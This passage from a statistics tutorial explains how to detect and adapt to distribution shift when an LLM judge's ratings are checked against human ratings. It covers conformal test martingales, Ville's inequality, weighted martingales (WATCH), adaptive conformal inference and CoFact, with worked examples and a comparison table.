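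Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method when they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data to 30% and 70% while the test data stayed at about 51%. Their estimates were off by 0.14 in either direction, while the formula based on error rates stayed within 0.007 on average. Without a shift, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032. A labelled sample of the new chatbot's answers lets the company check which assumption is more accurate.

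Neither method gives a range for a single answer, which still takes a prediction set.

### Predicting the next model's score

Suppose the company has released ten chatbots and wants to predict the eleventh's average human rating on a benchmark before anyone rates its answers. It has the judge's average and the human average for each of the first ten. The calibration items are now the chatbots, so there are only ten, however many questions the benchmark contains. The threshold for a 90% interval is the largest of the ten gaps between the judge's and human averages. With only ten gaps, a 95% interval would cover the whole scale.

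Each chatbot builds on the last, so the ten scores are unlikely to be exchangeable and the company can't treat them as if they were. Exchangeable scores would rise with every release only about once in 3.6 million (10!) times. The gaps between judge and human averages are a better choice, but they may have a trend too. If the judge is less accurate on better answers, the gap may grow with each release, and the eleventh gap would then probably be larger than each of the first ten.

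Measuring each gap from a fitted trend line wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the line would be fitted to the same ten chatbots. Related models also provide less information than an equal number of unrelated ones, and three of Landesberg and Narayan's five systems used the same Llama model. Zhang and Yang caution against generalizing from their three judge upgrades to upgrades in general.

Having people rate a random sample of the new chatbot's answers is usually the better choice, because it needs no assumption about earlier chatbots.

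## Detecting broken exchangeability and adjusting over time

If the company keeps paying people to rate a random sample of new answers, it can use these ratings to test whether the new answers are still exchangeable with the old ones and to adjust its prediction sets as misses occur.

### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a test that works like a betting game. Whenever a person rates a new answer, the company adds the gap between judge and human to the pool of all earlier gaps. If the pool now holds n gaps, the new one's p-value is

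p = (number of larger gaps + θ × number of equal gaps, including itself)/n

where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the answers are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent. Learning that the 300th gap is the largest so far reveals nothing about how the 299th ranked among the first 299, because every order of those 299 is still equally likely. This argument requires the pool to grow. If the company compared all new gaps with one fixed calibration set, the p-values would share that set's good or bad luck.

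A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each rating, the bettor picks a nonnegative function of p whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and the capital is then multiplied by the function's value. One such function is 1.5 − p, which pays off when p is small, meaning that the new gap is unusually large. Starting from the company's 299 gaps, four rounds might go like this:

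| New gap | Larger gaps | Equal gaps | θ | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 1.455 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 22 | 119 | 0.4 | 0.231 | 1.269 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.013 | 1.487 | 2.74 |
| 0 | 142 | 161 | 0.3 | 0.628 | 0.872 | 2.39 |

The capital is a *conformal test martingale*. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value, as in a fair game. Under exchangeability, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. Stopping can't raise the average capital above 1 in a fair game, so the bettor reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. A company that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If each rating multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, reaching 100 takes at least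 12 ratings.

The company may not know whether gaps will grow or shrink. Vovk and colleagues therefore divide the capital into three accounts, one for bets on small p-values, one for bets on large ones, and one that is not bet. Before each item, they redistribute 1% of the capital equally among the accounts, so that money can move to whichever bet starts winning.

The bettor may look only at past p-values, not at the data. *Betting on Moments* (2026), which proposes a newer betting strategy, notes that a martingale based on the full data would have to stay constant. Suppose each verdict is either right or wrong. A bet on the next verdict would have to be fair for every possible error rate, and only a bet that pays the same either way is. The p-values avoid this because they are uniform whatever the error rate.

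### Why continuous checking is safe

The capital at any moment is an *e-value*, because its expected value is at most 1 if the answers are exchangeable. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) contrasts e-values with ordinary tests, which lose their error guarantee when people look at the data repeatedly and stop when they like. Each look at an ordinary 5% test adds another chance of a false alarm, whereas Ville's inequality limits the total chance of a false alarm over all looks at the capital.

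Li compared an ordinary test with a betting test on streams in which nothing changed, each with about 240 checks of a judge against human labels. The ordinary test, repeated at the 5% level at every check, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in one data set and 67% in another. The betting test, set to allow at most 10%, raised them on 3%.

### How quickly an alarm comes

In exchange for this protection, a bettor loses money while nothing changes. With the function 1.5 − p, the capital typically falls to about 0.01 after 100 exchangeable answers. If the judge gets worse at that point, the capital must grow about 9,000-fold to reach 100. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) tested 9,298 handwritten digits for exchangeability. The capital grew to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ on the digits in their original order, but ended at 0.014 after he shuffled them.

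One remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, invests a new unit before every item and adds up the values of all the investments, so some of the money is always unaffected by earlier losses. Its guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will probably come eventually. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for one is at least 10,000 items.

The choice of score also affects the delay. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With a random forest and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed error (true quality minus prediction) and 222 when it was the absolute error. The company's gaps are absolute, so it would probably notice sooner that a judge had become more lenient if it tested signed differences.

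Small changes take many ratings to detect. Suppose a bettor bets only on whether each prediction set misses, and knows that the miss rate will rise from 10% to 20%. The best bet doubles the capital after a miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after a hit. The capital takes roughly 100 ratings to grow to 100 times its starting value. If the miss rate rises only to 12%, the best bet of this kind needs about 2,200 ratings.

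*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge in production whose operators have people label about 300 explanations a week. At that rate, the doubled miss rate would show up within days and the smaller rise after about seven weeks. But the operators oversample newer catalog items, where they expect most drift. Such a sample isn't exchangeable with the whole stream, so a martingale could raise an alarm only because of how they chose the items.

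### What the tests miss

A test on gaps can't detect a change that leaves their overall distribution the same. This may happen if the judge gets better at judging billing answers and worse at judging medication answers. Overall coverage then holds, but coverage for medication answers falls. The weekly reviews in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge* also repeatedly found kinds of failure that didn't show up in the agreement scores.

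Slow drift can escape detection because each new gap joins the pool and helps define what is normal. Vovk and colleagues call the resulting loss of power "decay". In one of their runs, the capital stopped growing partway through the red wines, once these were common enough in the pool to look ordinary. In Vovk's analysis of 740 records of absence from work, the evidence against exchangeability became strong only after about the 650th record.

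Without new human labels, the company can still test the texts, for instance by using each answer's distance from the nearest old answer as its score. In the wine experiment, a score like this gave the fastest alarms, with a median delay of 29. But it also reacts to harmless changes, and it can't detect conditional shift.

The absence of an alarm therefore does not prove exchangeability, just as Shihab and Afrin's labelled audit could miss large changes in small groups. Vovk follows the statistician Harold Jeffreys in treating a capital below 1 as support for the hypothesis, but this is too generous here. If every new gap were 0, perhaps because raters had started to copy the judge, the bettor in the table would lose money even though the data had clearly changed.

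### Weighted martingales

An ordinary martingale also raises alarms when only the mix of items has changed, which reweighting could handle. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales to separate this case from others. The first uses only the items, not their labels. When it detects a change, a classifier starts to estimate density ratios, and the second martingale, which uses labels, switches to p-values weighted by those ratios. The second martingale then tests the hypothesis that the weights are right and the labels for a given item behave as before.

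In a test on American medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in a way that didn't reduce coverage. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. When they changed the labels instead, the weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 items, depending on which of three data sets they used. A method that tracks the miss rate directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803.

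If only the second martingale raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose conditional shift. If both do, they diagnose a change in the mix that is too extreme for reweighting. These diagnoses are only suggestive, because the first martingale may have missed a change and both kinds of shift can happen at once. With text, a badly estimated density ratio could also cause an alarm.

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are right, but a counterexample with three observations disproves this. The corrected theorem adds the condition that new items may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Ordinary covariate shift meets this condition, but the software stops adding items to the pool once weighting begins. The later p-values then share one fixed calibration set, so the proof of the false-alarm limit doesn't strictly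 cover them.

### Adjusting the error level after each miss

Instead of testing for a change, the company can react to misses directly. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α by a working level αₜ that changes after every item:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a hit raises the working level by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller. A miss lowers it by 0.0045, as much as nine hits raise it, and makes the next set larger.

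If the level falls below 0, the set covers the whole scale and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it climbs above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The working level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps over T items gives

(number of misses) − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ

Since the right side is bounded, the miss rate differs from α by at most

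(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

For a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and 2,000 items, the bound is 0.905/10, or about 0.09, so the miss rate is between 1% and 19%. The equation for the number of misses gives a tighter upper limit, because the working level can fall only slightly below 0.1 before it reaches its floor. There can be at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses above the expected 200, so the miss rate is at most about 11%. The miss rate can therefore fall much further below 10% than it can rise above it, and when it is below 10% the sets are too cautious.

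The result holds for every sequence of items, even one that an opponent designs, so it doesn't need exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to forecasts of stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. For the four stocks they show, the adaptive version's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance, while the fixed-level version's coverage was at times far from the target, for instance with Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four out of 12 because the fixed-level version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

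The guarantee covers how often sets contain the human rating in the long run, not the probability that the next set does. Repeatedly giving nine sets that span the whole rating scale and then one empty set would meet a 90% target. The misses can also cluster, for example in the days after an update, or fall mostly on medication answers. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

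Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, take the opposite approach and keep exchangeability to get a guarantee about each item. The method suits a judge that learns from every new human rating. It compares a candidate rating for the new answer with each old answer, using the version of the judge that existed just before that old answer's rating came in. Coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for α = 0.10, however the judge changes. The company would have to keep the old versions and run them on each new answer.

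### When few true labels come back

Adaptive conformal inference requires checking after every item whether the set missed. If people have to rate every answer for this check, the judge saves no work. The company could instead have people rate a random sample of answers and update the level only on those. The bound would then apply to the rated answers, and the others should have a similar miss rate because their sets use the same working levels.

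Other methods need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the true label is learned only if the prediction set contains it. This might happen when a reviewer picks the best response from a shortlist and never sees the rest.

The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never checks the prediction sets it returns. For each item, it either returns a set or collects the true label instead. It collects labels for a random share T^(−1/3) of the T items, which is about 8% of 2,000 items or 1% of a million. It uses each label to evaluate every candidate threshold, then favors thresholds that would have given small sets containing the label.

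The price is a much looser guarantee. If M is the number of candidate thresholds and β is the chosen baseline, their regret bound implies an expected coverage of at least

β − T^(−1/3) × (1 + 2√(ln M))

With 11 thresholds and β = 0.90, the lower bound on coverage is only 57% for 2,000 items and 86% for a million, if every request for a label counts as a miss. Skalse and colleagues report that actual coverage can be higher. The proof also assumes that the sequence of items is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that adapts to the sets it receives.

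### Updating the weights without new labels

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks facts in a language model's responses without using new labels. It splits each response into separate claims, scores how likely each one is to be true, and removes those below a threshold. The aim is for at most 10% of the filtered responses to contain a false claim. The method sets the threshold using calibration responses with labeled claims, weighting each response by how common similar ones are now.

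CoFact re-estimates these weights at every step. It maintains several simple models of the density ratio, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps, and combines them according to their recent performance. The short-lived models can follow a sudden change, while the longer-lived ones give steadier estimates.

Hu and colleagues tested it on medical answers (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData) with four patterns of changing topics. The table gives the range across the patterns.

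| Data and method | Responses with no false claim | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, ordinary conformal | 81–83% | 91% |
| MedLFQA, CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
| WikiData, ordinary conformal | 88% | 78% |
| WikiData, CoFact | 90% | 75% |

Another CoFact experiment calibrated on the earlier half of WildChat+, a collection of real users' prompts, and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of 90% for about the first 50 steps and came close to it after step 150.

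Like other reweighting methods, CoFact assumes covariate shift. The first two tests met this assumption because Hu and colleagues changed only how often they drew each item. Those tests therefore show that CoFact can adapt to a changing mix of items, but they don't show how it performs under conditional shift.

Their theorem bounds the difference between the average error rate and the target. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

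max(T^(−2/3) V^(2/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2)

Here n is the number of calibration items, and V is the sum of the changes in the mix of items between consecutive steps. Hu and colleagues write that the bound approaches zero as T and n grow, but this also requires the mix to change more slowly over time. If it changes by the same amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T and the first term doesn't shrink.

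### What each method needs

| Method | New human labels | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale on gaps | One for every item tested | A limit on false alarms |
| Martingale on texts | None | The same limit, but no detection of conditional shift |
| WATCH | One for every item tested by the second martingale | Alarms when reweighting fails or labels change |
| Adaptive conformal inference | One for every item used in an update | A long-run miss rate for any sequence |
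| Skalse and colleagues | About 8% of 2,000 items, 1% of a million | A looser long-run coverage guarantee |
| CoFact | None | A long-run error rate if only the mix changes |

Li's fixed set of labelled answers needs no new labels either, but it detects only changes in the judge, and detecting small changes requires a large set. With 50 answers, re-scoring one for every 20 new items, the method detected a slightly more lenient judge in 7% of runs. With 200 answers and one re-scoring for every five new items, it did so in 100% of runs on one data set and 83% on another. Li also warns that the labels can become outdated if people's standards change.

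Most companies would benefit most from collecting a steady random sample of human ratings, because they can use the same ratings to run a martingale and to update the working error level. After an alarm, the company should calibrate on newly collected ratings. The ratings that set off the alarm are likely to include an unusually bad run, so a threshold based on them alone would tend to be too large.
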